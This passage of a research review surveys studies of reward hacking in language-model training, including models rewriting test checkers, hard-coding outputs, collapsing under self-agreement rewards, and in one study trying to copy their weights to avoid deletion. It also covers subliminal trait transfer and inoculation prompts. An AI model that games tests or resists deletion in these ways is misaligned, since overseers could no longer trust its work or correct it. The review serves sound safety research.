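If the model assigns 97% to "6" and 3% to "7", $C$ is −0.13. If it assigns all ten digits equal probability, $C$ is −2.30. As with TRACE, the score for the trace is the area under the curve. $C$ tends to climb as the reasoning proceeds on honest traces, but on traces that hide a shortcut it tends to be high from the start, which the researchers call premature answer commitment.

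They compared this score with TRACE and with a monitor, GPT-4o, that read the traces. These are the F1 scores for a three-billion-parameter Qwen model that had trained with leaked answers:

| Detector | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o reading the trace | 0.622 | 0.384 |
| TRACE | 0.902 | 0.658 |
| Premature commitment | 0.904 | 0.748 |

The commitment score took 0.35 seconds per maths problem, compared with 3.82 seconds for TRACE. Across three small models, it did about as well as TRACE in maths and better in code. But Zhang and colleagues tuned the thresholds of both methods on labelled examples of shortcuts, and a developer has no labelled examples of a loophole they don't know about.

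In both sets of experiments, the researchers planted the loopholes. The results show that shortcuts the model doesn't mention in its reasoning pass an answer check and usually fool a reader too, but they cannot show how often this happens in ordinary training.

### Whether answer-based rewards favour sound reasoning

The best case for answer checks comes from Microsoft Research Asia. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove that rewarding answers alone makes sound reasoning more common, provided that sound traces reach the right answer more often than unsound ones ($\alpha > \beta$). If $p$ is the current share of sound traces and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward, the average GRPO advantages are

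$$\text{sound: } \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{unsound: } \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}.$$

In the example of 100 attempts, $p$ is 0.4, $\alpha$ is 1, $\beta$ is 0.1 and $\sigma$ is about 0.50. Each attempt that passes gets an advantage of +1.08, including the 6 unsound ones, and each of the 54 failures gets −0.92. The 60 unsound attempts therefore average −0.72, so training makes unsound reasoning less common overall, even though it rewards the 6 that passed.

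Wen and colleagues then tested this on real models. The usual metric, Pass@K, counts a problem as solved if any of $K$ attempts has the right answer. The researchers introduced CoT-Pass@K, which also requires the reasoning in that attempt to be correct. An eight-billion-parameter model judged the reasoning in each attempt three times, and the researchers checked some of its hardest cases by hand. On Pass@K, the base model caught up with a version trained by reinforcement learning as $K$ grew. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained version stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, even at 1,024 attempts. The benefit was less clear on two easier benchmarks and absent on one with many physics problems.

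The base model's response to one AIME problem shows why the two metrics differ. The problem concerns rhombuses whose corners lie on a hyperbola and whose diagonals cross at the origin. The model assumed the rhombus was a square and put the crossing point away from the origin, but still arrived at the correct answer, 480. Pass@K gives this response full credit, while CoT-Pass@K gives it none because the reasoning is wrong.

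Wen and colleagues also repeated a published training run and found that the share of right answers with sound reasoning rose from the start, but slowly. On the easier training questions, nearly every answer was right after 180 steps, but a substantial fraction of the reasoning traces still had flaws. On the harder questions, answers improved faster than reasoning did.

This seems to conflict with the flat 30% that Ding and colleagues found on the same kind of maths problems. The two teams trained different models and used different judges, and the judges could account for part of the gap. If a judge wrongly faults a quarter of sound traces, the measured rate can never fall below 25%. Ding and colleagues found that several models they tried as judges were overcritical and objected to things like unsimplified fractions. Qwen3-32B probably makes fewer such mistakes, but even a modest error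 rate would hide some improvement.

The theorem also concerns the total amount of unsound reasoning, and one kind of shortcut can spread while that total shrinks. Suppose 2 of the 60 unsound attempts copy a leaked answer and always pass, and 4 of the other 58 pass by luck. After two rounds of filtering and training in which the model perfectly reproduces the mix of attempts that passed, unsound attempts fall from 60% of its output to about 5%. Copied answers rise from 2% of the output to nearly 5%, and from a thirtieth of the unsound attempts to almost nine-tenths. Their share of the output then levels off, because sound attempts in this example also always pass.

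Wen and colleagues acknowledge that training can reinforce a model's biases if they happen to produce right answers. Their metric could miss some of these cases, because a judge that reads the trace may accept a neat derivation built around a leaked answer. To settle the question, researchers would need to track each type of shortcut separately during training and test whether the model silently copies answers, for example by changing the hints. The evidence so far suggests that answer checks work well against ordinary mistakes but poorly against tricks that reliably produce the expected answer.

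### Checking the reasoning as well

If checking answers misses some bad reasoning, developers can score the trace too. Ding and colleagues give a reward of 1 for a right answer with sound reasoning, 0 for a right answer with unsound reasoning, and −1 for a wrong answer. GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the average, so it reinforces right answers with unsound reasoning while most attempts fail and the average is negative, then discourages them once most attempts succeed and the average is positive. The researchers chose this design because they had found that unsound solutions speed up learning early on, when the model can rarely produce sound ones. The design reduced the share of right answers with unsound reasoning and improved scores on maths and science benchmarks.

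Mang and colleagues instead had a model grade each trace against a rubric written for that problem. This cut miracle steps by 71% compared with answer-only rewards. The share of 2024 AIME problems with at least one verified solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%.

Such checks can work without people marking individual steps. Uesato and colleagues trained a reward model only to predict whether a solution would reach the right answer. Its predictions matched human judgements of the steps 85% of the time, but matched the answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Reinforcement learning against this reward model reduced faulty traces from 12.4% to 5.5%. The researchers suspect that recognising a bad step in maths is easier for a model than working out the answer, and warn that this may not hold in other subjects, where bad steps more often lead to good results.

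A check on the trace is still a proxy, and a model can learn to exploit it. The survey by Liu and colleagues reports that reward models that score each step are often better at picking the best of several finished solutions. Their advantage is less clear during reinforcement learning, because their scores are noisier and can be severely hacked. Zhang and colleagues found that two top-ranked reward models readily accepted polished traces that hid a shortcut. Among the maths responses these models accepted, the share with correct answers was 9.4 percentage points higher than the share with faithful reasoning. The reward models made better choices when traces flagged by the commitment score carried a written warning.

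Bad reasoning is less likely to pass a check of formal proofs, but such checks cover only part of a trace. *VeriLogic* (2026) rewards a model for its answers and for logical proofs that a program can verify, but does not verify every sentence of the surrounding reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) has a separate model try to predict the answer from the question and the trace. This could expose a trace that doesn't support its conclusion, but a trace written to justify a leaked answer could still pass.

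### When the model supplies the check

All of these methods need a correct answer or a separate judge, but the agreement reward in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* needs neither. The researchers had a seven-billion-parameter maths model attempt each problem 32 times and rewarded the attempts that matched the most common answer. If 20 of the 32 attempts at Beth's problem give 7 when the correct answer is 6, those 20 earn the reward and any correct attempts get nothing.

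Early in training, the model's accuracy on new competition problems rose to a peak of about double its starting level, whichever of the three problem sets it trained on. With two of the sets, this peak matched the one the same model reached with access to the true answers. With the hardest set, DAPO, which has about 17,000 problems, it reached 75% of that level.

On DAPO, accuracy began to fall after about 400 to 600 steps, and the reward jumped at the same time. The model had started to write nearly random tokens followed by the same final answer to every question. This strategy is optimal under the reward rule, because when every attempt ends in the same answer, agreement is perfect and the reward is always 1. Anyone who read a few outputs would have noticed the problem, but a developer who watched only the reward would have thought the model had improved sharply.

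The researchers tried several remedies for the collapse. Holding back 1% of DAPO with true answers was enough to show when to stop training, since accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set. Training also stayed stable, with similar accuracy, when they took the majority answers once from the original model and kept them fixed. That suggests the collapse depended on the model's ability to change the answers it was graded against as it learned. Training on only the easiest third of the problems prevented the collapse for three full passes through the data. They could select these problems without true answers by choosing the ones on which the model's attempts agreed most.

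Self-assessment can go wrong even without training. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 rewrote college application essays five times, while a second copy scored each draft and suggested changes. The judge's scores rose well above those of human readers, who thought the essays stopped improving and then got worse in the last round. Another copy of the judge, which saw each essay without the earlier drafts and comments, gave scores close to the human ones. Scores were most inflated when the author and judge could see the same history, and the effect was milder with GPT-4. Pan and colleagues suggest that an author and judge built on the same model misread the instructions in the same way, and that a shared history makes this worse.

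Automatic tests do not solve the problem if an agent can keep working until it passes them. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that repeatedly revise a program to improve its score on public tests, and used hidden tests to measure real improvement. On KernelBench, which involves speeding up code for graphics processors, 73.8% of the optimisations raised the public score without improving the hidden one. On ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm problems, the figure was 46.8%. The rate rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100.

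This definition of hacking is broad, since it includes programs that merely fit the public tests too closely. The increase shows that the same check becomes less reliable the longer an agent optimises against it. It is not reward-hacking drift, because the agents revised programs instead of training on their own traces. The follow-up study, *SpecBench* (2026), extends the measurements to longer programming tasks.

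Zhao and colleagues also had the agents critique their own work, at random or after a large jump in the public score. This lowered the hacking rate on KernelBench by 17 to 19 points in some cases. On ALE-Bench, it did not consistently reduce hacking and in some settings increased it.

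## Whether a trace passes on the habits behind it

Even if a developer had a perfect check and trained only on honest solutions, the traces could still contain reasoning about hacks. If a model brings up a trick, rejects it and then solves the problem properly, training on that trace makes both the honest solution and bringing up tricks more likely. The simple model of the loop leaves out this effect, and predicts that hacking would disappear after one round because the training data would contain no hacks to copy.

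### Honest solutions that increased hacking

In the experiment behind *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, the second effect won. Azarbal and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini coding problems together with their test cases, one of which was wrong. A correct program fails the wrong test, so the only way to pass them all is to hard-code the expected output for that case. The experiment had four steps:

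1. The researchers added a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message) telling the model to pass the tests "even if you must special-case your solution". With this prompt, the model hacked 28% of the time.
2. They sampled ten solutions per problem and kept only honest ones. A language model judged which were honest, and the researchers then inspected the data by hand and removed two or three hacks that the judge had missed. This left 146 examples.
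3. They deleted the system prompt from the examples, so that each trace seemed to answer an ordinary request.
4. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these examples and tested it on new problems of the same kind.

The fine-tuned model hacked significantly more often than the original. When the researchers skipped the third step and left the system prompt in the examples, hacking fell. The problems were the same and the solutions equally honest in both cases, so the missing prompt must account for the difference. Hacking also increased in a multiple-choice version, where the model reasoned and then picked either an honest program or a hard-coded one. That version needed no judge, so mislabelled hacks are unlikely to explain the result.

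The traces suggest what the model learned. Half of them mentioned a test case, 32% included a stated intention to pass the tests, and 20% included a remark that a test was wrong. One task was to return the smallest of three numbers, but a test gave 20 as the correct answer for 10, 20 and 0. The trace mentioned the mistake and a "simple conditional structure" that could work around it, then gave the correct one-line program. Most traces were less suggestive. The researchers drew ten at random and rated seven innocent, one borderline and two suspicious.

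Talk of passing tests is a normal response to an instruction when the system prompt is present, but training on the same text without the prompt teaches the model to bring up the tests unasked. Supervised fine-tuning also weights every token equally, and the reasoning for these short problems is often longer than the program, so much of the training acts on the reasoning rather than the honest answer.

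Developers have ordinary reasons to make the same swap. They may sample with a long, carefully written prompt that improves a model's answers, then train without it so that the model no longer needs it. STaR also does this when it gives the model the correct answer as a hint, then leaves the hint out of training. Training on these hinted traces could teach a habit of writing towards a known answer, even if every step is valid.

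### Why hacking fell in some models

Azarbal and colleagues also trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest traces, again without the system prompt. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already hacked at high rates before the training. Still, every model hacked more after training without the prompt than after training with it.

The starting rate could explain the mixed results. A hack of this kind takes two steps: the trace brings up the trick, and the model then uses it. Fine-tuning on the honest traces pulls the first step towards its frequency in the training data and makes the second less likely. These invented figures show how the same data could push two models in opposite directions:

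| | Traces that bring up the trick | Share of those that use it | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, before training | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Model A, after training | 30% | 40% | 12% |
| Model B, before training | 90% | 80% | 72% |
| Model B, after training | 50% | 60% | 30% |

Model A learns to think about tricks more often, and this outweighs its greater restraint in using them. Model B already thought about tricks constantly, so the honest data makes it both think about them less and use them less often when it does. If this is right, longer training might eventually reduce hacking in Model A too, because the rate at which it acts on these thoughts (second column) could keep falling towards zero while the rate at which it has them (first column) stays near the level in the data. One reader of the post predicted something similar, but the published results do not test it.

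Honest traces can contribute to drift because a developer usually starts with a model that rarely hacks, and in such a model these traces can increase hacking. As hacking becomes common, the same traces would start to reduce it, so this mechanism alone is unlikely to drive hacking to very high levels.

Another objection is that filtering out hacks may leave mostly problems that are hard to hack. On these problems, a model told to hack may still talk about the tests before giving an honest answer, so the training set could contain an unusual amount of talk about tests. Sampling ten solutions per problem reduces this bias. Even if the model hacks a problem 90% of the time, the chance that all ten samples are hacks is $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, so the problem stays in the data about two times in three.

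Azarbal and colleagues also report that training on the honest traces without the system prompt produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on only hacks. A reader rightly disputed this comparison, because the ordinary training kept the system prompt, so the model could learn to hack when told to rather than in general. When the researchers trained on hacks without the prompt, they got the most hacking of all. The honest traces are therefore harmful in this setting, but much less harmful than hacks when both are trained on without the prompt.

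### Learning from the reasoning or from the answer

The most useful missing control would be to train on the honest programs without the reasoning. If hacking still rose, the programs themselves would have to be passing on the habit. Several readers suggested this control, and some expected that hacking would no longer rise. Azarbal and colleagues agreed that the control would be informative.

Alex Turner, who supervised the project, takes the result as support for the view that reward reinforces the computations that led to it. On this view, a model rewarded for an honest answer also becomes more likely to repeat whatever it did to reach that answer. A reader pointed out that this combines a claim about the trace's text with a claim about the computation behind it. Training on a trace certainly makes its text more likely, but it does so through whatever parameter change is easiest, which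 may not reinforce the computation that originally produced the text. The experiment supports the claim about text, because the traces contained talk about tests that the model could copy. It is weaker evidence about habits that leave no mark in the trace, and the argument about hidden shortcuts depends on those habits.

According to O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security tasks and found that those given a teacher's exact traces outperformed those given high-level summaries. The students were trained with supervised fine-tuning and a small amount of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* presents protecting exact traces as a matter of cyber safety, but the company also has a commercial reason to hide them from competitors. The finding is about skill rather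 than bad habits, but it indicates that the exact wording of a trace carries something useful that a summary loses.

A student can also learn a lot with no reasoning to copy. In *CoT-Proxy*, Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) trained students on a teacher's actions and left the space for reasoning empty, with a penalty to keep each student close to its original behaviour. They then turned reasoning back on and tested the students on AppWorld, a benchmark of multi-step tasks in simulated apps. With Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B as the teacher, the share of tasks solved rose from 7% to 18% for a four-billion-parameter student and from 12% to 25% for a 32-billion-parameter student. The students acted like the teacher but reasoned in their own style. Adding short summaries of the teacher's reasoning raised the smaller student's score to 35%.

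Removing the traces would not protect a student from a teacher that hacks, since the hacks are in the actions. But a developer could sample honest solutions and train on them without the reasoning, which might pass on the honest behaviour without the talk about tests. Nobody in these studies measured hacking after such training, and the gain from adding summaries suggests that the student would lose some capability.

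### How a trait can pass through unrelated text

In the perfect-labels experiment, a careful reader could have found and removed the traces that talked about tests. Cloud and colleagues reported a more troubling effect in 2025, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the design:

1. A prompt gives the teacher a trait, for example by telling it that it is obsessed with cats.
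2. The teacher writes something unrelated, such as continuations of lists of numbers like "845, 778, 982".
3. The researchers fine-tune a student on these lists, which never explicitly mention the trait.
4. They ask the student questions that would reveal the trait, such as what its favourite animal is.

The student sometimes picks cats, and it may also adopt a matching style, such as opening its answer with "Purrfect!" Filtering out mentions of cats could not have prevented this, because there were none.

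The teacher and student in these experiments start from the same model. A short derivation shows why that matters. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting parameters, and suppose that a little training has moved the teacher to $\theta_0+\varepsilon v$. On some set of prompts, let $J$ be the matrix that gives the change in the model's outputs for a small change in each parameter. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $\varepsilon Jv$. If the student takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its parameters change by

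$$\Delta=\eta\,\varepsilon\,J^{\top}Jv.$$

The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

$$v\cdot\Delta=\eta\,\varepsilon\,\lVert Jv\rVert^2\ge 0.$$

The student's update therefore never points against the teacher's, whatever the prompts are about. If $v$ was a gradient step that increased the teacher's preference for cats, training the student to imitate the teacher's number lists cannot reduce the student's preference for cats, at least for small steps.

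For example, a model might output $ax_1+bx_2$, where $a$ controls its liking for cats. The teacher and student both start with $a=b=0$, and training then raises the teacher's $a$ to 0.1. On an input unrelated to cats, $(1,-3)$, the teacher outputs 0.1 and the student outputs 0. One training step toward the teacher's output, with a step size of 0.1, raises the student's $a$ to 0.01 and lowers its $b$ to −0.03, so the student likes cats slightly more.

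The derivation guarantees the direction of the change but not its size. If the trait barely affects the outputs on the chosen prompts, $Jv$ is close to zero and the student picks up almost none of the trait. The derivation also assumes that the teacher differs from the student by a little training, whereas the cat-loving teacher differed only by its prompt. It guarantees nothing for a student with different starting parameters, which could match the number lists by changing parameters that have nothing to do with cats.

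Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 family, and also showed it in a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. Schrodi and colleagues later found it in Google's four-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The 2026 paper challenges how general the effect is. Its title attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of added ones. If that is right, developers who update all of a model's parameters may face little risk. The OpenAI results can't settle the question because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

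Subliminal learning also does not fully explain the perfect-labels result. A purely subliminal effect should have appeared only in GPT-4o-mini, the model that produced the traces, but the traces also increased hacking in other OpenAI models, relative to training that kept the system prompt. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, so Azarbal and colleagues think a subliminal component may have added to the visible one.

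### What a shared starting point means for self-training

Self-training comes close to the ideal conditions for subliminal learning. Each round of STaR and ReST-EM restarts from the original pretrained model, so the model that generates the traces and the model trained on them have identical starting parameters.

If text can pass on a trait that isn't visible in it, restarting gives less protection, because a tendency to hack could survive the restart even after a filter has removed every hack. The hacking rate would then stay above the simple model's prediction of zero.

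Imitation alone moves the student towards the teacher, so subliminal learning better explains why a habit persists than why it grows. If a model that hacks 5% of the time writes the training data, subliminal learning might lead its student to hack up to 5% of the time, but it gives no reason to expect 10%. For the rate to climb, something else has to favour hacks, such as a test that hacks can pass.

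Training a model on its own outputs may not even preserve reward hacking. In Africa and Mani's experiments, the hacking generally faded under this training, whereas a strong subliminal effect should have preserved it. However, the hacking in those experiments may have been unusually brittle.

A student distilled from another developer's model usually doesn't share its teacher's starting point. *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026) tested this case with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the teacher. On 76 pairs of questions, the teacher's answers were 45 points more censored on questions sensitive in China than on matched controls. The researchers used the teacher's outputs to train students built on an American model to reason about finance. The students got better at finance, but their censorship stayed at the level of the original American model. The study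 comes from CTGT, a company that offers its own finance model, and it tested only one kind of trait. The derivation would lead us to expect this result, but finance questions may also have given the trait little chance to affect the text.

The risk therefore depends on where the traces come from. A developer who trains on another company's traces mostly needs to worry about what they contain, but one who trains a new model on traces from an older version of the same model may also have to worry about the older version's habits.

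### Changing the prompt between sampling and training

If deleting a request for hacking can make honest data harmful, adding one might make hacked data less harmful, which is the idea behind inoculation prompting. Two groups arrived at it separately in 2025, and both called their papers *Inoculation Prompting*.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python solutions that all hard-coded the answer to a visible test. For the inoculated runs, they added an instruction to each training example, such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case". At test time, they removed the instruction and ran the model's programs on the visible test and two hidden ones. They counted a program as correct if it passed all three tests and as a hack if it passed only the visible one.

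Inoculated models hacked less and solved more problems than models trained on the same data without the instruction. With two of the four instructions, the model was better than before training, although every example it had seen was a hack. The researchers suggest that it still learned Python syntax and how to follow instructions. When half of the examples were correct solutions, the model was better than before training with all four instructions.

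Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, show that inoculation can block one habit without blocking another. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on GSM8K solutions rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. Without inoculation, the model learned both habits. When each training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, but still often in capitals. An instruction about capitals suppressed the capitals but not the Spanish. They also found early signs that inoculation can block subliminal learning.

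They suggest that the instruction works by making the unwanted behaviour less surprising. In supervised fine-tuning, the push on the score of the correct next token is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives it. If the first token of a hard-coded answer has a probability of 2% after an ordinary request and 70% after a request for hard-coding, $1-p$ falls from 0.98 to 0.30. With the instruction, training therefore puts less pressure on the model's general behaviour to change. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) puts more weight on context, arguing that inoculation ties the behaviour to prompts that will not appear in normal use.

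The evidence for the first explanation is mixed. Wichers and colleagues tested the method in coding and three other settings: agreement with wrong answers, toxic replies and a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. Instructions that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training generally protected better against it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. But the instructions protected the Qwen model even though none of them made it hack before training. It may have learned to follow them during fine-tuning. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites work by Riché and Warncke that attributes part of the benefit to having any fixed prompt in training and then removing it. That can't be the whole explanation, because irrelevant instructions, such as one not to write C#, gave much less protection in the coding experiments.

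Small changes in wording can also matter a lot. In the experiments on agreeing with users, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. The protection also seemed to weaken with longer training on the coding and toxicity tasks. In two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested, inoculation made the model more willing to misbehave when a prompt asked it to, which is a drawback of tying a habit to a prompt instead of removing it. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* also describes research in which statements that resembled the training instruction triggered bad behaviour, even when they meant the opposite.

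Reinforcement learning adds a difficulty because the model writes its own training data. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) gives an example of an inoculation prompt for this case. The prompt warns the model that some training environments have loopholes, describes tricks such as ending a program before the tests run, and asks it to "Please reward hack whenever you get the opportunity". A model that complies will get plenty of practice at hacking and little at the real task. Khalifa and colleagues, for instance, saw hacking rates near 100% with an inoculation prompt in place and almost no hacking after removing it.

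Recontextualization avoids some of this by using one prompt for sampling and another for training. In the version Wichers and colleagues outline for reinforcement learning, the model answers an ordinary prompt $x$ at each step, and training then treats the answer $y$ as a response to a modified prompt $x'$ that asks for the bad behaviour. The model does not see the request while it writes, so it has no added reason to hack. If it hacks anyway, the update mainly strengthens the model's tendency to hack when asked. This reverses the perfect-labels experiment, which sampled with the request and trained without it. Azarbal, Gillioz and others applied the approach to reinforcement learning later in 2025, and they report in their paper's title that it "mitigates specification gaming", another name for reward hacking.

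Developers already use inoculation in large training runs. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Anthropic has disclosed that it used inoculation to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. The same paper cites a 2026 study by Wong and colleagues, which found that inoculation only partly protects against reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

The main obstacle with hidden shortcuts is that the instruction has to describe the habit, which the developer may not know. A broad instruction only partly replaces a specific one. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models on narrow bad behaviour, including reward hacking. Such training can make a model malicious in unrelated conversations, and adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced that malice. But after the researchers removed the instruction, the models still showed the narrow behaviour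 they had trained on, including reward hacking.

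## Whether a few cheating examples grow under reinforcement learning

A shortcut that a model copies from its training data may stay rare. Hidden shortcuts compound only if later reinforcement learning makes them more common. Khalifa and colleagues tested this in *Countdown-Code*, where they could follow the same hacks from a teacher's solutions into a student model and through reinforcement learning.

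### A puzzle that a model can solve or rig

Countdown is an arithmetic game in which the player must reach a target by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing a few given numbers, using each exactly once. Khalifa and colleagues turned it into a programming task with two files. `solution.py` contains the numbers, the target and an empty slot for the answer, and `test.py` contains a function that checks the answer. The model returns edited versions of both files, so it can change the puzzle or the checker as well as fill in the slot.

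In one puzzle, the numbers are 6, 83, 96 and 10 and the target is 57. An honest answer is 83 − 96 ÷ 6 − 10. Two of the trained models did not find it and hacked in different ways. One rewrote the checker to accept any answer. The other worked out that 96 + 83 + 6 − 10 = 175 and changed the target to 175.

Both hacks earn a proxy reward of 1 because the edited test passes. The researchers compute the true reward by checking the answer against the original numbers and target, and it is 0 for both. An attempt counts as a hack if its proxy reward is 1 and its true reward is 0. The true reward plays no part in training. It is exact and takes almost no compute, so counting hacks doesn't require a judge. The count misses attempts in which the model rewrites the checker but also gives a correct answer.

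### What about 190 hacks did

The teacher was o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 of its attempts, with summaries of its reasoning, and kept the 15,599 that earned the proxy reward. o4-mini had sometimes cheated, without being told to, when it couldn't find a solution. Those attempts also earned the proxy reward, so they stayed in the final dataset and made up 1.2% of it, or about 190 traces.

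The researchers used GRPO to train eight open student models, with between three and eight billion parameters, on new puzzles, either directly or after fine-tuning on the o4-mini traces. Without the fine-tuning, only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack. The other six got better at the puzzles, even though they could have edited the checker at any time.

After fine-tuning, hacking rates were still close to zero, but in several models they began to climb within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up hacking 96% of the time when it always chose the most likely next token, and 85% of the time with random sampling. Qwen3-8B reached a similar peak. Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero.

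Going from 1.2% to 85% multiplies the odds of a hack by about 470, or nearly nine doublings. In the simple model of the loop, that would take about nine rounds of filtering at $r = 2$, but here it happened in one run of reinforcement learning.

Fine-tuning might have made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct more prone to hacking whatever the traces contained. To test this, the researchers removed the hacks from the dataset and repeated both stages of training:

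| Starting point for reinforcement learning | Hacking rate afterwards |
|---|---|
| Original model | Near zero |
| Fine-tuned on traces without hacks | Near zero |
| Fine-tuned on traces with 1.2% hacks | 96% |

The loophole was open in all three cases, so the hacks in the data explain the difference for this model. The middle row is the most relevant to the claim about model-generated reasoning, because o4-mini wrote those traces too and they caused no drift toward hacking. Honest traces did increase hacking in the perfect-labels experiment, but the researchers there had asked for hacks while sampling and then deleted the request, whereas o4-mini worked from an ordinary prompt.

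Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct hacked about 60% of the time after reinforcement learning alone, so the reward was enough to cause hacking without the data. Outsiders usually can't separate the two causes in commercial models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially increases reward hacking across leading developers' models. But the researchers had no access to the training environments, so they could not tell how much of the increase came from exploits that training had rewarded and how much came from the general style of reasoning it teaches.

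Countdown-Code is also an incomplete test of the claim about compounding. Its traces came from a different, stronger model, so it tests distillation rather than self-training. It covers only one cycle, and no hacking student was used to teach another model. It had no comparison group of students trained on human solutions, so it doesn't show whether people would have supplied fewer hacks or whether students would have picked up human hacks less readily.

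### How the data shaped the hacking

To test whether the share of hacks matters, Khalifa and colleagues built sets of 2,000 traces in which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks, and trained three small models on each. In all three models, the sharp rise in hacking came later with 5% hacks than with the larger shares. Llama-3.2-3B's hacking rate ended near 80% with every share. Qwen2.5-3B's levelled off at about 19% with 5% hacks and at roughly 50% with the larger shares.

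More surprisingly, Llama-3.2-3B hacked about 80% of the time after training on the 5% set, compared with less than 20% after training on the full dataset in the main experiment. Yet the 5% set contains only 100 hacks, about half as many as the full dataset. The thousands of honest traces in the full dataset seem to have kept the hacking rate down. That fits the simple model, in which clean text dilutes the hacks, although training on the full dataset also involved much more fine-tuning.

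With 5% hacks in its fine-tuning data, Qwen2.5-3B hacked about 19% of the time, well below the 60% it reached with no fine-tuning. If a model would find the loophole without fine-tuning, training it on a teacher's traces may reduce its hacking even when a few of those traces contain hacks.

The fine-tuning data also seems to have determined which hack spread. Nearly all of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's hacks rewrote the checker, as some of o4-mini's had done. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which was trained by reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target instead of the checker. The two models also differ in size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training. Still, a developer who finds a student model using the same hack as its teacher has good reason to inspect the fine-tuning data. Even text that only describes a hack can teach a model about it, as the *research note on negated reward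 hacking* found with synthetic documents.

### Hacking beyond the puzzles

Khalifa and colleagues then gave the students problems from HumanEval, a standard set of short Python tasks, with up to three tests per problem visible and the rest hidden. They used GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, to look for programs that copied values from the visible tests or returned a constant that happened to pass them.

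Among programs that passed the visible tests, the share of hacks rose from 3% in the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 38% after both stages of training, and from 4% to 41% in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. In Qwen3-8B, the share was 3% after fine-tuning and 17% after reinforcement learning. On harder problems from the programming site LeetCode, the final share was between 10% and 14% for all three models.

One HumanEval task asks for the largest number smaller than $n$ that divides $n$. Both visible tests used prime numbers, for which the answer is 1, and a student wrote a program that returns 1 for every input. In a comment, the student wrote that it was overriding the implementation "to make the test pass". The same student had learned to rewrite the checker in the puzzles, so it had learned something broader than one trick.

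It is hard to say how much broader. The HumanEval prompt had the same two-file format as the puzzles and also told the model that only passing the test would earn a reward. GPT-5-nano's labels agreed only moderately to substantially with human annotators' labels.

In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor, Chua and colleagues found that hacking can spread to new tasks without any reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned models on 1,073 short conversations written by GPT-4o. In each, a user sets a harmless task, such as writing a poem or a simple function, and explains how they will score it. The response is poor work that games the score. A judge model removed any example that contained lies or dangerous advice.

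After this training, GPT-4.1 preferred graders who were likely to overlook bad answers and wrote reward functions that gave it the maximum score. When it played chess through a computer terminal, it tried to hack the game 94% of the time. It also gave some malicious answers to unrelated questions and sometimes tried to copy its weights to avoid deletion. Training on only the coding examples did not produce the malicious behavior, which is mildly reassuring about reinforcement learning on code.

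These models were trained on far more hacks than the Countdown students were, but the effects remained when Taylor and colleagues mixed the hacks with many more ordinary conversations. In Countdown-Code, by contrast, students fine-tuned on data containing 1.2% hacks almost never hacked the puzzles until reinforcement learning began to reward it.

An older experiment comes closer to self-training. GPT-3.5 Turbo trained on its own answers for 15 rounds, each with 400 examples chosen as the best of five samples. Its hacking rose 2.6-fold on unfamiliar datasets, and by between 1 and 19 percentage points on the four test datasets. Nobody planted any hacks, so the rise came from the model's own outputs and the selection among them. The model also wrote more often in its traces about how someone would evaluate the answer.

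That experiment favoured hacking because every training prompt rewarded bad behaviour. It is also unclear how much of the rise came from selecting hacks, because in related tests, fine-tuning the same model on honest examples increased hacking in most settings too.

### How rare a hack can be and still take off

If a hack is so rare that the model never tries it, reinforcement learning cannot reward it. Everything above that point is a matter of speed, according to Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026). The company asked a one-billion-parameter Llama model for stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded a particular word:

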